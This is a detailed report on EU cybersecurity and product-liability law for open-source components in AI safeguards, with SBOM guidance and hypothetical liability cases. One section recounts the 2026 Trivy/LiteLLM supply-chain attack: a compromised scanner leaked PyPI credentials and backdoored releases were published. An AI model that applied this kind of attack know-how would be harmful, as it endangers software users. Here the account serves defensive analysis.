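A steward must have a written cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must also cooperate with the authorities that supervise products on the market. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* explains that its reporting duties depend on the help it gives a project:

- a steward that only manages the brand, events or donations has nothing to report;
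- one that provides the servers for development must report severe security incidents affecting them;
- one that helps develop the software must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting.

Stewards' reporting duties start on 11 December 2027, more than a year after manufacturers' do. In OpenSSF's reading, authorities can't ask a steward for a product risk assessment or a software bill of materials, which only manufacturers have to produce.

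Stewards don't face administrative fines for breaking the Act, as the European Commission confirms on its page about open source. An authority can still order a steward to correct a failing. The vendor can treat the foundation's policy as evidence that somebody will deal with reported flaws, but not as a guarantee that a particular release is secure.

### Security attestations that do not exist yet

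Thousands of companies may use the same logger, and it would be wasteful for each to repeat the same checks. Article 25 therefore allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes in which developers, users or others assess an open-source component against some or all of the Act's requirements. Manufacturers could then use the resulting attestation in their due diligence. As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have set up such a programme.

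Open-source organisations have lobbied for attestations. *ORC's Joint Statement* (Giacomoni, 2026) sets out the position of Open Regulatory Compliance, which argues that attestations would reduce the overall burden and could bring projects long-term funding. That funding is hard to predict because it depends on manufacturers paying for something they can currently do without. Attestations would also have to keep up with new releases, since a check of version 1.4 wouldn't reveal a hole that appeared in 1.5.

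### Reporting attacks and flaws

The Act's reporting rules already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They report to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through a single online platform.

| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
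|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware | An early warning |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A fuller notification |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available, for a vulnerability | A final report |
| One month after the 72-hour notification, for an incident | A final report |

The vendor must send the early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an attack, even on a weekend. It is "aware" once an initial assessment has given it a reasonable degree of certainty. According to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), the reporting platform doesn't record that moment, so the vendor should note it in its own files. The vendor must also tell the affected customers.

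Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the duty covers products that were on the market before September 2026 and that fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. The duty continues after the support period ends.

Under the final guidance, a manufacturer must notify the authorities of a flaw in a borrowed component only if the flaw is exploitable in its own product and attackers have exploited it there, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. If attackers have exploited a flaw in the logger only against another company, the vendor may report it voluntarily but must still address it in its own product.

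From December 2027, Article 13(6) will also require the vendor to tell a component's maintainer about any flaw it finds in the component. If the vendor has written a fix, it must share the code, though the maintainer may reject it. The duty covers only flaws in the component itself and only the version the vendor uses. It doesn't apply if the vendor can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw, or if the component no longer has a maintainer.

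This is the only point where the law requires companies to give something back to the volunteers. Under the draft, the requirement doesn't cover a fault that arises only from how the vendor combined the module with other code. The Commission only encourages the vendor to report such a fault, although the report could help other integrators who might make the same combination.

### Why a web-only version may fall outside the Act

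The Act covers the vendor's program because the employer installs it on its own servers. If the vendor ran the program itself and recruiters used it only through a web browser, the Act generally would not cover it. Under the final guidance, software that users only access remotely is not a product with digital elements.

The exception is remote software that a product needs for one of its functions. If recruiters installed an app that sent CVs to the vendor's servers for ranking, the ranking software on those servers would count as part of the product.

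The same flaw in the logger could therefore leak an applicant's data either way, but the vendor's duties under the Act would depend on how recruiters opened the program. The web version would still have to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, and another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, sets security rules for cloud providers. Neither law contains the four suggested checks on components.

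### Trivy and LiteLLM: an attack that came through a security tool

LiteLLM is an open-source Python library that lets a program use language models from many companies. The vendor might well use it for the model that writes explanations of the rankings. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages.

The attackers got in through Trivy, an open-source scanner that developers use to search software for known vulnerabilities. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) traces the attack to an automated workflow that the attackers abused in Trivy's project. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates this first step to 19 March. Trivy's team contained it within about three hours, but the attackers were back by 22 March, according to Pluto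 Security's *Analyzing the Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM*.

LiteLLM's developers ran the security scanner Trivy in the automated system that checks their code. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that attackers used the compromised scanner to obtain the maintainer's PyPI credentials, which let them publish under LiteLLM's real name. The developers' statement, reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, confirms that versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 were compromised and names Trivy as the suspected origin.

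The first malicious version of LiteLLM appeared at 10:39 UTC and the second 13 minutes later. The second included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malicious code could run even if no program was using LiteLLM. That file exposed the attack. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that the code accidentally kept multiplying until it crashed a researcher's system, and that researchers discovered the compromise at 11:48. PyPI blocked the package about three hours after the attack began. At LiteLLM's usual 3.4 million downloads a day, people would have downloaded it about 425,000 times in those three hours, though many of those downloads would have been older, harmless versions.

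Would the Act's suggested checks have helped?

| Check | Effect in this case |
|---|---|
| CE marking | None, since the attackers used the project's real name and credentials |
| Update history | None, and a record of frequent updates would have been reassuring |
| Vulnerability database | None at first, because nobody had discovered the attack for 69 minutes |
| Additional security tests | Perhaps, if the company had first installed the new version on an isolated machine |

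A database search works well once somebody has reported the problem. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), an entry in a public database, now points to the malicious files in both versions. A company that knows which versions it used can search the database to find out whether it ever installed one of them.

Using fixed versions of dependencies clearly worked, but it isn't among the four checks. LiteLLM also offers its proxy server as a Docker image, a package that includes the other software the server needs. Customers who ran the official image were safe because its dependency versions were fixed and it did not fetch the bad releases from PyPI. A vendor that ships only the versions it has tested gets the same protection. Waiting a few days before installing a non-urgent update would also have been enough here.

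The Act's reporting duties did not yet apply in March 2026. If the same thing happened now, a manufacturer whose product included version 1.82.8 would probably have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, because the Act counts the execution of malicious code in a product as a severe incident.

Article 13(5) covers only components that a manufacturer builds into its product, so it would not cover Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's developers used while making it. The general risk assessment must also cover development and production, so a careful manufacturer would include such tools in it. In the CV-ranking example, the vendor may run the bias-testing library only in its own lab. If the lab computer also holds the password for publishing the program's updates, attackers who compromised the library could steal it, as in the Trivy attack. The vendor should keep that password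 on a different machine.

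## What can a software bill of materials show about a safeguard?

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, can show that the CV-ranking program contains the approval module, which version it is, and whether that version has a known security flaw. It can't show that the module is running or that it has ever stopped a rejection. The Cyber Resilience Act will require the vendor to have an SBOM from 11 December 2027.

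### How a generator makes the list

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Companies rarely write one by hand. They use a tool called a generator, which usually reads one of two files kept with the code. The project file names the packages the developers chose and often allows a range of versions. The lock file is the better source because it records the exact version of every package installed, including those that other packages brought along ("transitive dependencies"). The generator then writes the list in a standard format, usually SPDX or CycloneDX.

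In 2021 a US government agency, the NTIA, published the first minimum contents for a software bill of materials. They had seven fields: supplier, component name, version, other identifiers, dependency relationships, the list's author and the time. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced that version on 29 July 2026, after a draft in August 2025. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with 17 other agencies from the US and abroad. The new version has 17 data fields, including a licence, a digital signature and a hash (a fingerprint calculated from a file). It also replaces "supplier" with "producer", because people disagreed about whether a distributor was a supplier.

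The 2026 elements create no legal duties. European Commission staff contributed to them, but with a note that they don't interpret EU law.

If the vendor follows them in January 2028, its entry for the approval module might look like this. The name and details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component name | review-hold |
| Producer | The review-hold project |
| Version | 2.3.1 |
| Identifier | pkg:pypi/review-hold@2.3.1 |
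| Hash | SHA-256, followed by 64 characters |
| Licence | MIT |
| Dependency relationships | The CV-ranking program includes review-hold, which includes a package for managing queues |
| Author and time of the list | The vendor, 10 January 2028, 09:00 UTC |
| Generation context | During the build |

The identifier combines the package's source (PyPI), name and version so a computer can look up the package. The hash lets the vendor confirm that the file it ships is the file it tested, since changing a single character produces a different hash. CISA recommends naming the project, or the organisation that maintains it, as the producer of an open-source package. If neither is clear, whoever compiles the bill of materials should mark the origin as unknown.

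### From an entry to a security alert

A vulnerability scanner looks up each component and version in public databases of known flaws. Suppose that in March 2028 a database lists a flaw in all versions of review-hold before 2.3.4, which lets someone release a rejection in a colleague's name. The vendor uses 2.3.1, so the scanner raises an alert. Without an SBOM, somebody at the vendor would have to remember that the program contains the module, or search for it.

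The alert doesn't prove that an attacker could use the flaw in this program. If the flaw is in the module's own review page and the vendor has built a different page, the program may be safe. The vendor can tell its customers this in a VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) notice, which states whether a particular flaw affects a particular product. But *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) points out that VEX is only a format for communicating the conclusion. Somebody at the vendor still has to examine the code to reach that conclusion.

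Most of that work may be unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues checked 113 alerts from 16 open-source projects by hand and confirmed only nine, a false-alarm rate of 92%, mainly because the projects never used the flawed part of the code. Tracing which functions each program calls removed about 62% of the false alarms. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the study covered so few projects. In the four Python projects, for example, they confirmed 4 of 28 alerts, all in the same project.

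The fault that matters most to the applicant, sending a rejection that a recruiter had stopped, probably wouldn't raise an alert, because it isn't a security flaw and vulnerability databases wouldn't normally list it. But once the vendor learns of the fault from the project's bug reports, its SBOMs will show which releases of its program contain the faulty version.

### Who has to produce an SBOM

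Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to draw up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a commonly used, machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover at least the product's top-level dependencies, meaning the packages it uses directly. The vendor must therefore list the approval module but may leave out the queue package that came with it.

This minimum requires only top-level dependencies. If the LiteLLM library had entered a program through another package, an SBOM that did no more than meet the minimum would have left it out, and a company searching its SBOMs after the attack of March 2026 wouldn't have found it. The American elements of 2021 had the same limit, which CISA has since dropped, explaining that it reflected what the tools of the time could do and not what people needed to know. The 2026 elements ask for every component, including transitive dependencies.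 The vendor should list them all too, which takes little extra work if it has a lock file.

The SBOM is part of the product's technical documentation, which the vendor must keep available to the authorities for at least ten years. The Act doesn't require the vendor to publish it or give it to customers. An employer that wants the SBOM should ask for it in the contract.

The AI Act doesn't require an SBOM, but its Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe, where relevant, any third-party tools and how the provider used, integrated or modified them. For a safeguard, this description is more informative than a component's name and version, because many failures result from how the provider connected the parts.

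In the United States, federal agencies can ask for an SBOM when they buy software. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements, Directs Agency-Led and Risk-Based Approach* (2026), memos from 2022 and 2023 had directed agencies to have suppliers state that they followed government guidance on secure development. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew both memos on 23 January 2026. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, its director, Vought (2026), called the old process "unproven and burdensome".

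Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and choose checks that suit their risks. Their contracts may require suppliers to provide a current SBOM on request. For cloud platforms, that requirement should cover the "runtime production environment", meaning the software actually running. The 2022 memo had also left SBOMs to each agency's discretion, so the January change affected suppliers' statements more than SBOMs. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* notes that the January memo refers to the 2025 draft of the minimum elements, since the final version came out six months later. An agency that wants the current fields should name the final version in its contracts.

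### How accurate the lists are

Two SBOM generators can produce very different lists for the same program. *Mind the Gap* (Prado, Boinot and colleagues, 2026) ran three widely used generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and compared the results with the projects' lock files. One of the generators was Trivy, which is also the security scanner that attackers used to reach LiteLLM. The table shows what share of the packages in the lock files each tool listed, on average.

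| Generator | JavaScript | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The JavaScript figures are low mainly because packages that developers use only while making the software, such as testing tools, are left out. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished product needed and none of the 4,930 development packages. In projects that used other package managers, it listed both kinds. Leaving out development packages is defensible because customers don't receive them. But attackers target them too, and the bias-testing library is one of them if the vendor runs it only in its own lab.

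Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM for any project without a lock file. An empty SBOM is particularly misleading because a scanner will find no flaws in it.

The tools also leave individual fields blank. None of the three ever filled in the supplier, and only cdxgen recorded hashes. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that every tool it tested was less than 20% accurate on suppliers and licences. According to *Beyond Compliance* (2026), the SBOMs that GitHub generates automatically lack supplier information and often exact versions. Without an exact version, a scanner either reports flaws that the component may not have or ignores the component. The vendor will therefore probably have to enter the supplier of its approval module by hand.

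Zhou and colleagues had a more encouraging result: Syft and Trivy produced identical, complete lists when given lock files from Python, Rust, Ruby and PHP projects. However, they compared only names and versions and took the lock file as the correct answer, so the result shows that the tools can copy a lock file faithfully, but not that a company ships what its lock file lists. They also found Trivy complete for Rust, whereas Prado and colleagues put it at 84%, perhaps because the projects and tool versions differed. Lock files are also often missing. Of the 243 Python projects, 220 had none, and when the researchers tried to generate them automatically, they succeeded for only 42 of those. They used a single package manager, so other tools might do better.

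Many SBOMs are also missing the links between components. Zięba-Kozarzewski (2026), in *No Edges, No Verdict*, analysed 77,092 SBOMs from public code repositories and found that 52.9% had no dependency relationships. One automated system had produced almost half of the files, but the share was still 42.3% when those files were excluded. The links help a vendor see which package brought in a flawed component and whether the program can reach it. Some software treats a component with no link as unreachable and dismisses its flaws. In a trial on 18 SBOMs, this rule suppressed 5 of 14 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited. One of the five was Log4Shell, a well-known 2021 flaw in a logging library.

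CISA writes that if an SBOM doesn't list a component, the recipient should be able to conclude that a new flaw in that component doesn't affect them. Given these figures, relying on that conclusion would be rash. The 2026 elements contain no test for missing components, though CISA suggests looking for them with tools that examine the finished program.

The number of organisations that act on their SBOMs is unclear, and none of these studies counted them. ENISA (2026) surveyed organisations about SBOM adoption, tools and barriers, but even a high adoption rate would not show how often an alert leads to a repair.

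### What the formats for AI add

An ordinary SBOM might list the guard model as a file with a name, a version and a hash. Extensions for AI can also record how the developer trained the model and what its limits are.

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the AI and Dataset profiles that SPDX added in version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024. The AI profile covers a model's origin, type, training data, training settings, test results and known risks. It has a field for whether a system can act without human involvement, and another for the decision threshold behind a reported test result. Neither field would establish how the CV-ranking program works in use, because an employer could switch off the approval step after the vendor wrote the SBOM, and the threshold in the developer's test may not be the one in the product. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026), which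 presents a tool for filling in the profile automatically, notes that few such tools exist.

CycloneDX lists a model as a component and attaches a model card to it. The card can name the training datasets and describe the model's intended uses, technical limits and fairness assessments. It can also contain test results for a particular kind of data, with a confidence interval. The vendor could record its filter's 89% detection rate there, along with the confidence interval.

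In practice, most of these fields are empty. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated CycloneDX files for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. The files scored an average of 54 out of 100 for completeness.

| Information about the model | Share of files that contain it |
|---|---|
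| Licence | 73% |
| Training or other datasets | 39% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| Intended use | 0% |
| Degree of autonomy | 0% |

Nearly every file had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder. The zeros probably result more from the generator than from the models, since some developers do state what their model is for. A company that relies on the generated file will see a blank either way, so it should also read the developer's documentation.

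The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for an AI system's software bill of materials (SBOM) on 12 May 2026. Its seven groups of elements cover the SBOM itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The elements for each model include a hash, the training methods and the known limitations. Those for each dataset include its origin and whether it contains sensitive data.

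The G7 list suits a guard model well. Its examples of security controls include input and output filters, and its description of the system's data flow could show whether explanations pass through the guard before a recruiter sees them. It suits the approval module less well, because no element covers human oversight. The group considered adding a system's level of autonomy but did not, noting that countries may deal with this differently, for instance through safety rules. CISA's July elements add no fields for AI and refer readers to the G7 list. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the list to change as AI develops, according to its *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

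### What an SBOM leaves out, and how to fill the gaps

If the employer's IT staff disabled the hold on rejections on 5 June, an SBOM made on 6 June would list the same components as one made on 4 June, because the program would still contain the same packages. The vendor and the employer need other records to show what the safeguard does.

| Question | What the SBOM contains | A record that could answer it |
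|---|---|---|
| Does the module run? | Its name and version | A regular comparison of the rejections sent with those the module released |
| Which threshold is in force? | Usually nothing | A copy of each configuration, with the time of the change and who made it |
| Does anyone review its alerts? | Nothing | For each case, who opened it, when they decided and what they decided |
| Does it work? | At most some test results | A test report with the hashes of the exact files and settings tested |

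Comparing the number of rejections the e-mail server sent with the number the module released shows whether any bypassed the module. If the server sent 4,000 in a week and the module released 3,100, then 900 went out without passing through it. Neither a log message that the module has started nor a runtime SBOM, such as US agencies may request for cloud platforms, would reveal this.

The vendor can include some information about settings in the SBOM. CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code, but also to include configuration files that matter for security. If someone changes the guard model's threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, the configuration file's hash will change. But the hash doesn't reveal either number, so the vendor has to save the file itself to keep a record of the threshold. The vendor's SBOM describes the program as it was shipped, so it won't show settings the employer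 changed later.

A review log should record when a recruiter opened each case as well as the decision. A recruiter who rejects 500 cases an hour spends an average of 7.2 seconds on each, which a list of approvals alone might not show. The employer is also monitoring recruiters by keeping the log, so it must comply with data protection and employment law when using it.

A reader can use the hashes in a software bill of materials (SBOM) to check whether a test report applies to the product. If the vendor tested version 2.3.1 of the module but shipped 2.3.4, the hash in the report won't match the one in the SBOM.

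### Whether an SBOM helps its owner in a dispute

An SBOM has a date and, under the 2026 elements, a signature, so it is good evidence of what the vendor knew to be in its product. That evidence helps a vendor that acts on the SBOM and can hurt one that doesn't. This is a judgement based on what SBOMs contain, because no published court decision seems to have depended on one yet.

Suppose a public database lists a flaw in the logger on 1 February 2029, and attackers use the flaw to steal applicants' data from the employer on 1 March. The vendor's SBOM shows that it shipped the flawed version. If the vendor received an alert on 2 February and released a repaired version on 6 February, its records help it by showing that the employer had more than three weeks to install the repair. If the vendor did nothing, the SBOM and the database entry show that it could have known about the flaw for a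 month before the theft.

False alarms make this harder. A vendor that receives hundreds of alerts will dismiss most of them, and after an attack the one that mattered will look obvious. The vendor's best protection is to record why it dismissed each alert when it does so. A VEX notice can serve as that record, but a wrong notice could be damaging, especially if it told customers they weren't affected and they delayed an update as a result.

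Blank fields can also be informative, because under the 2026 elements the author should state whether missing information is unknown or withheld. If the vendor marks the approval module's producer as "unknown", an opponent might ask why the vendor built its human oversight on a module whose origin it didn't know. Marking the producer as "withheld" would show that the vendor knew who it was and chose not to say.

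The vendor probably could not protect itself by failing to make a software bill of materials. That would breach the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Commission's draft guidance does not excuse a vendor for failing to look for listed flaws. An expert could often still identify the packages from the employer's installed copy, which would let the vendor's opponent prove that the flaw was there. The vendor would also lose the evidence that it had repaired the flaw promptly.

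The rejected applicant's lawyer could use an SBOM to identify which version of the approval module the program contained. The project's public bug reports might then show that people knew about the fault before the vendor released the program. The vendor doesn't have to volunteer the SBOM, so the applicant might need a court order to get it.

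## Who pays under EU law when a safeguard fails and someone is harmed?

The company that supplied the finished product usually has to pay, even if the faulty safeguard in it was free software that volunteers wrote. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person has to show only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the company was careless. The Directive doesn't cover the volunteers unless they develop or supply their software as a business.

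The Directive covers only certain kinds of harm, though. Somebody who is injured after the self-harm filter in a wellbeing chatbot fails could receive compensation, but the rejected applicant in the CV-ranking example can't, because discrimination and lost income aren't covered on their own.

### Which companies are liable

Before the new rules, it was unclear whether software was a product (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) now includes software in the definition of a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The Directive therefore covers vendors that offer their programs only through a web browser, which the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover.

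Anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it is its manufacturer. This includes the provider of an AI system under the AI Act.

| Party | When it is liable to the injured person |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer of the product | The product is defective, possibly because of a component that the manufacturer built in or let somebody else build in |
| Manufacturer of a component | The component is defective and made the whole product defective |
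| Company that substantially modifies a product | It acted outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplied the product or put it into service |
| Importer or authorised representative | The manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Distributor | Nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request |

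A manufacturer is liable only for components within its control. A chatbot company that merely makes it technically possible for customers to add their own filter, or recommends a few brands, has not consented to the filter they choose, so that filter is outside its control. If the company ships the filter with the app, it has clearly consented.

To define a substantial modification, the Directive first refers to product safety law, which for an AI system may mean the AI Act's definition. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. A clinic that removed a chatbot's filter and then offered the chatbot to patients could become liable in this way. Januschewsky expects the same to apply to anyone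 who copies an open-source project, rebuilds it and supplies it to customers as their own product.

### Free software, and the company that builds it in

Article 2(2) of the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course of a commercial ...". Recital 14, in the Directive's explanatory introduction, adds that contributing code or publishing it in an open repository doesn't put a product on the market unless this is part of a business. As under the Cyber Resilience Act, the exclusion ends if the developer charges a price or demands personal data for purposes such as marketing.

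According to Recital 15, if a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, an injured person can claim from that manufacturer for the software's defects, but not from the people who wrote it. The binding text supports this, because Article 8 makes a manufacturer liable for defective components and Article 4 defines a component as "any item, whether tangible or intangible".

In the CV-ranking example, the two volunteers behind the approval module are clearly outside the Directive. The foundation behind the bias-testing library probably is too, since non-profit organisations normally don't supply open-source software as a business. The logger is a harder case because its maintainer gives away one edition and sells another. As under the AI Act, commercial supply can be free of charge, so a court could decide that the Directive covers the free edition because it is meant to attract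 customers for the paid one.

The same doubt affects free guard models from large companies such as IBM, Mistral and OpenAI. Recital 26 treats products given away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial. Januschewsky, who runs a small business, wouldn't rely on the exclusion for a free tool on a company website, though he isn't certain. Until a court decides, a company that publishes a guard model to promote its other products should assume the Directive may apply to it.

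### A wellbeing chatbot whose filter fails

In this hypothetical case, a company releases a wellbeing chatbot in Germany in March 2027 and advertises it to people who are anxious or depressed. The app uses an open-source filter that unpaid volunteers maintain to detect users who may hurt themselves. When the filter flags a user, the app is supposed to stop the conversation and show a crisis line number.

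A user describes in German slang how he intends to hurt himself. The filter doesn't detect the danger, the chatbot answers as if he were joking, and he injures himself. He loses €9,000 in wages while he recovers and pays €3,000 for treatment.

The Directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. The user was physically injured, so his claim includes treatment costs and the wages he lost as a result, €12,000 in total. Compensation for pain depends on national law. The German bill allowed it under general civil law (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025, updated August 2026).

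#### Was the chatbot defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public at large is entitled to expect. The court must consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people will foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. The intended users here include people in distress, and the company knows that they may write in slang.

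A single missed message doesn't prove a defect, because even good guard models miss some harmful messages and the Directive doesn't require perfection. The company would have a reasonable defence if the filter had done well in German tests and missed one very ambiguous remark, but a poor one if it had tested the filter only in English. A warning that the app "may not detect every emergency" wouldn't help the company's defence, because warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

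If a product's "very purpose" is to prevent damage, the court must also consider its failure to do so. The recitals give the example of a smoke alarm. This rule fits a self-harm filter sold on its own better than it fits the chatbot, whose main purpose is conversation.

#### How the user proves his case

The user still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if he presents enough evidence to make his claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. He might ask for the log of the conversation, the filter's settings, the company's test results and the software bill of materials. The company can't refuse merely because something is a trade secret, though the court can take steps to keep it confidential.

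Evidence that doesn't exist yet, such as a list of all the German messages the filter has missed, may be harder to obtain. Recital 42 covers documents the defendant has to compile from what it already holds. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law expressly lets courts order defendants to compile such documents, while Finland's limits orders to how existing evidence is presented. The Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties, so national law determines whether the volunteers have to hand anything over.

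The court must also presume a defect or a causal link in certain situations. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

| What has happened | What the court presumes | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The company doesn't disclose evidence as required | Defect | It withholds the filter's test results |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect | It lacks a protection that the law requires for users at risk |
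| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable or ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | The filter had crashed and the app ran without it |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A user harms himself after the app ignores a clear warning |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Proof would require an explanation of how the model works inside |

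The presumption about safety rules links compensation to the duties in the AI Act. The recitals specifically mention products that lack the means of logging that the law requires. The provider of a high-risk AI system without this feature could therefore face a presumption of defect as well as a fine, if the rule was meant to protect against the damage in question. An ordinary wellbeing chatbot probably isn't high-risk, so this may not help the user. The app would probably be a medical device if the company marketed it as a treatment for depression, and more safety rules would then apply.

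The causal link may be the hardest thing to prove, because the company can argue that the user would have hurt himself anyway. A court decides what damage is "typical" primarily from similar cases, and there won't be many involving chatbots at first. The user may therefore need the last presumption in the table. He would have to show that proof is excessively difficult, which he could do without explaining the AI system, and that the missed warning was a likely cause.

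Courts in different countries may apply these rules differently. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Directive leaves terms such as "obvious malfunction" and "excessive difficulty" undefined. It also says that Sweden regards the presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although the recitals state that lawmakers wanted to avoid this. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording for the last presumption, which might not be compatible with the Directive.

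#### What the company can say in its defence

The company can avoid liability by proving one of the exceptions in Article 11, but most are of little use here.

- **The defect arose later.** A manufacturer isn't normally liable for a defect that probably didn't exist when it released the product. This doesn't help if the cause is software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. The chatbot company can update its app, so it remains responsible. It might have a defence if it had offered a repaired version and the user hadn't installed it.
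- **Nobody could have discovered the defect.** The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not what the company happened to know. Published studies already show that guard models can do much worse in other languages than in English. Finland's draft doesn't allow this defence at all, while Germany and Sweden keep it.
- **The law required the defect.** The defect must result from compliance with a legal requirement, which seems unlikely for a filter that misses slang.

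Liability also isn't reduced because a third party contributed to the harm, for example by hacking the app. It can be reduced if the injured person was at fault. A company might argue this about self-harm, but the argument seems weak when the filter was there to protect people at risk of harming themselves.

The user has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to sue generally ends ten years after the product was released, or 25 years after release for injuries that take a long time to appear.

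#### Why the licence doesn't protect the company

The chatbot's terms of use might exclude all liability, and the filter's MIT licence does, but neither affects the user's claim under the Directive. Article 15 prohibits contracts and national laws from limiting or excluding liability to an injured person. Otherwise, any manufacturer could avoid liability by putting an exclusion in its terms.

The chatbot company therefore has to pay the €12,000 itself, unless it has insurance. It has no claim against the volunteers under the Directive, and the licence would probably defeat a claim under national law too. The user could still sue the volunteers for negligence, because the Directive leaves such national rules in place. But he would have to prove that they owed him a duty of care and breached it, which would be difficult if they had never heard of the app.

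### If the filter's maker earns money from it

Now suppose a company makes the filter and charges app developers a monthly fee for it. The code is still open-source, but the filter is a commercial product. If a defect in the filter made the chatbot defective, the user can claim the full €12,000 from either company, though he can't collect it twice.

The filter company has an additional defence if the chatbot's design, or the chatbot company's instructions to the filter company, caused the problem. For instance, the chatbot company might have accepted messages with danger scores up to 0.95, although the filter's documentation recommended a limit of 0.6. If the missed message scored 0.8, the filter worked as described and the chatbot company is responsible.

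Otherwise, the company that paid can seek a contribution from the other under national law. For example, a court might find the filter company responsible for 75% of the damage and the chatbot company for 25%.

| Who pays the user first | What it can recover from the other company | What each company finally bears |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company, €12,000 | €9,000 | Filter company €9,000, chatbot company €3,000 |
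| Chatbot company, after waiving its claim | Nothing | Filter company nothing, chatbot company €12,000 |
| Filter company, €12,000 | €3,000 | Filter company €9,000, chatbot company €3,000 |

The second row is possible because Article 12(2) protects small software makers. An integrator can't recover anything from the maker of a defective software component if the integrator waived that right by contract and the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet total of at most €10 million. These figures include linked and partner companies, so a large group can't use a tiny subsidiary to qualify.

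In the third row, the user can still sue the filter company because he never agreed to the waiver. He might do so if the chatbot company has gone bankrupt. A small software maker might therefore also ask the integrator to promise to reimburse whatever the maker has to pay an injured person, although that promise is worth little if the integrator goes bankrupt.

Article 12(2) requires a contractual agreement for the waiver, and it isn't clear whether an open-source licence alone would count as one. A small company that sells its filter should put the waiver in its sales contract. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak bills left out Article 12(2), and that the German government considered it unnecessary because of existing contract law. If national law already lets companies agree to such waivers, larger software makers may be able to use them too.

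### Why the rejected applicant needs other laws

The applicant in the CV-ranking example may have lost a well-paid job because the approval module released a rejection that a recruiter had stopped. Her lost salary doesn't result from an injury, so lawyers call it pure economic loss. According to Recital 24, pure economic loss, discrimination and privacy infringements don't by themselves trigger liability under the Directive.

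If the rejection caused a medically recognised depression, she might have a claim for that illness, but she would have to show that the program lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, which is an odd test for hiring software. The Directive wouldn't help her if attackers stole her data from the logger, because it covers destroyed or corrupted data but not leaked data.

Other laws may apply:

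- **Equality law.** National laws that implement the EU's anti-discrimination directives can give her compensation, normally from the employer. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.
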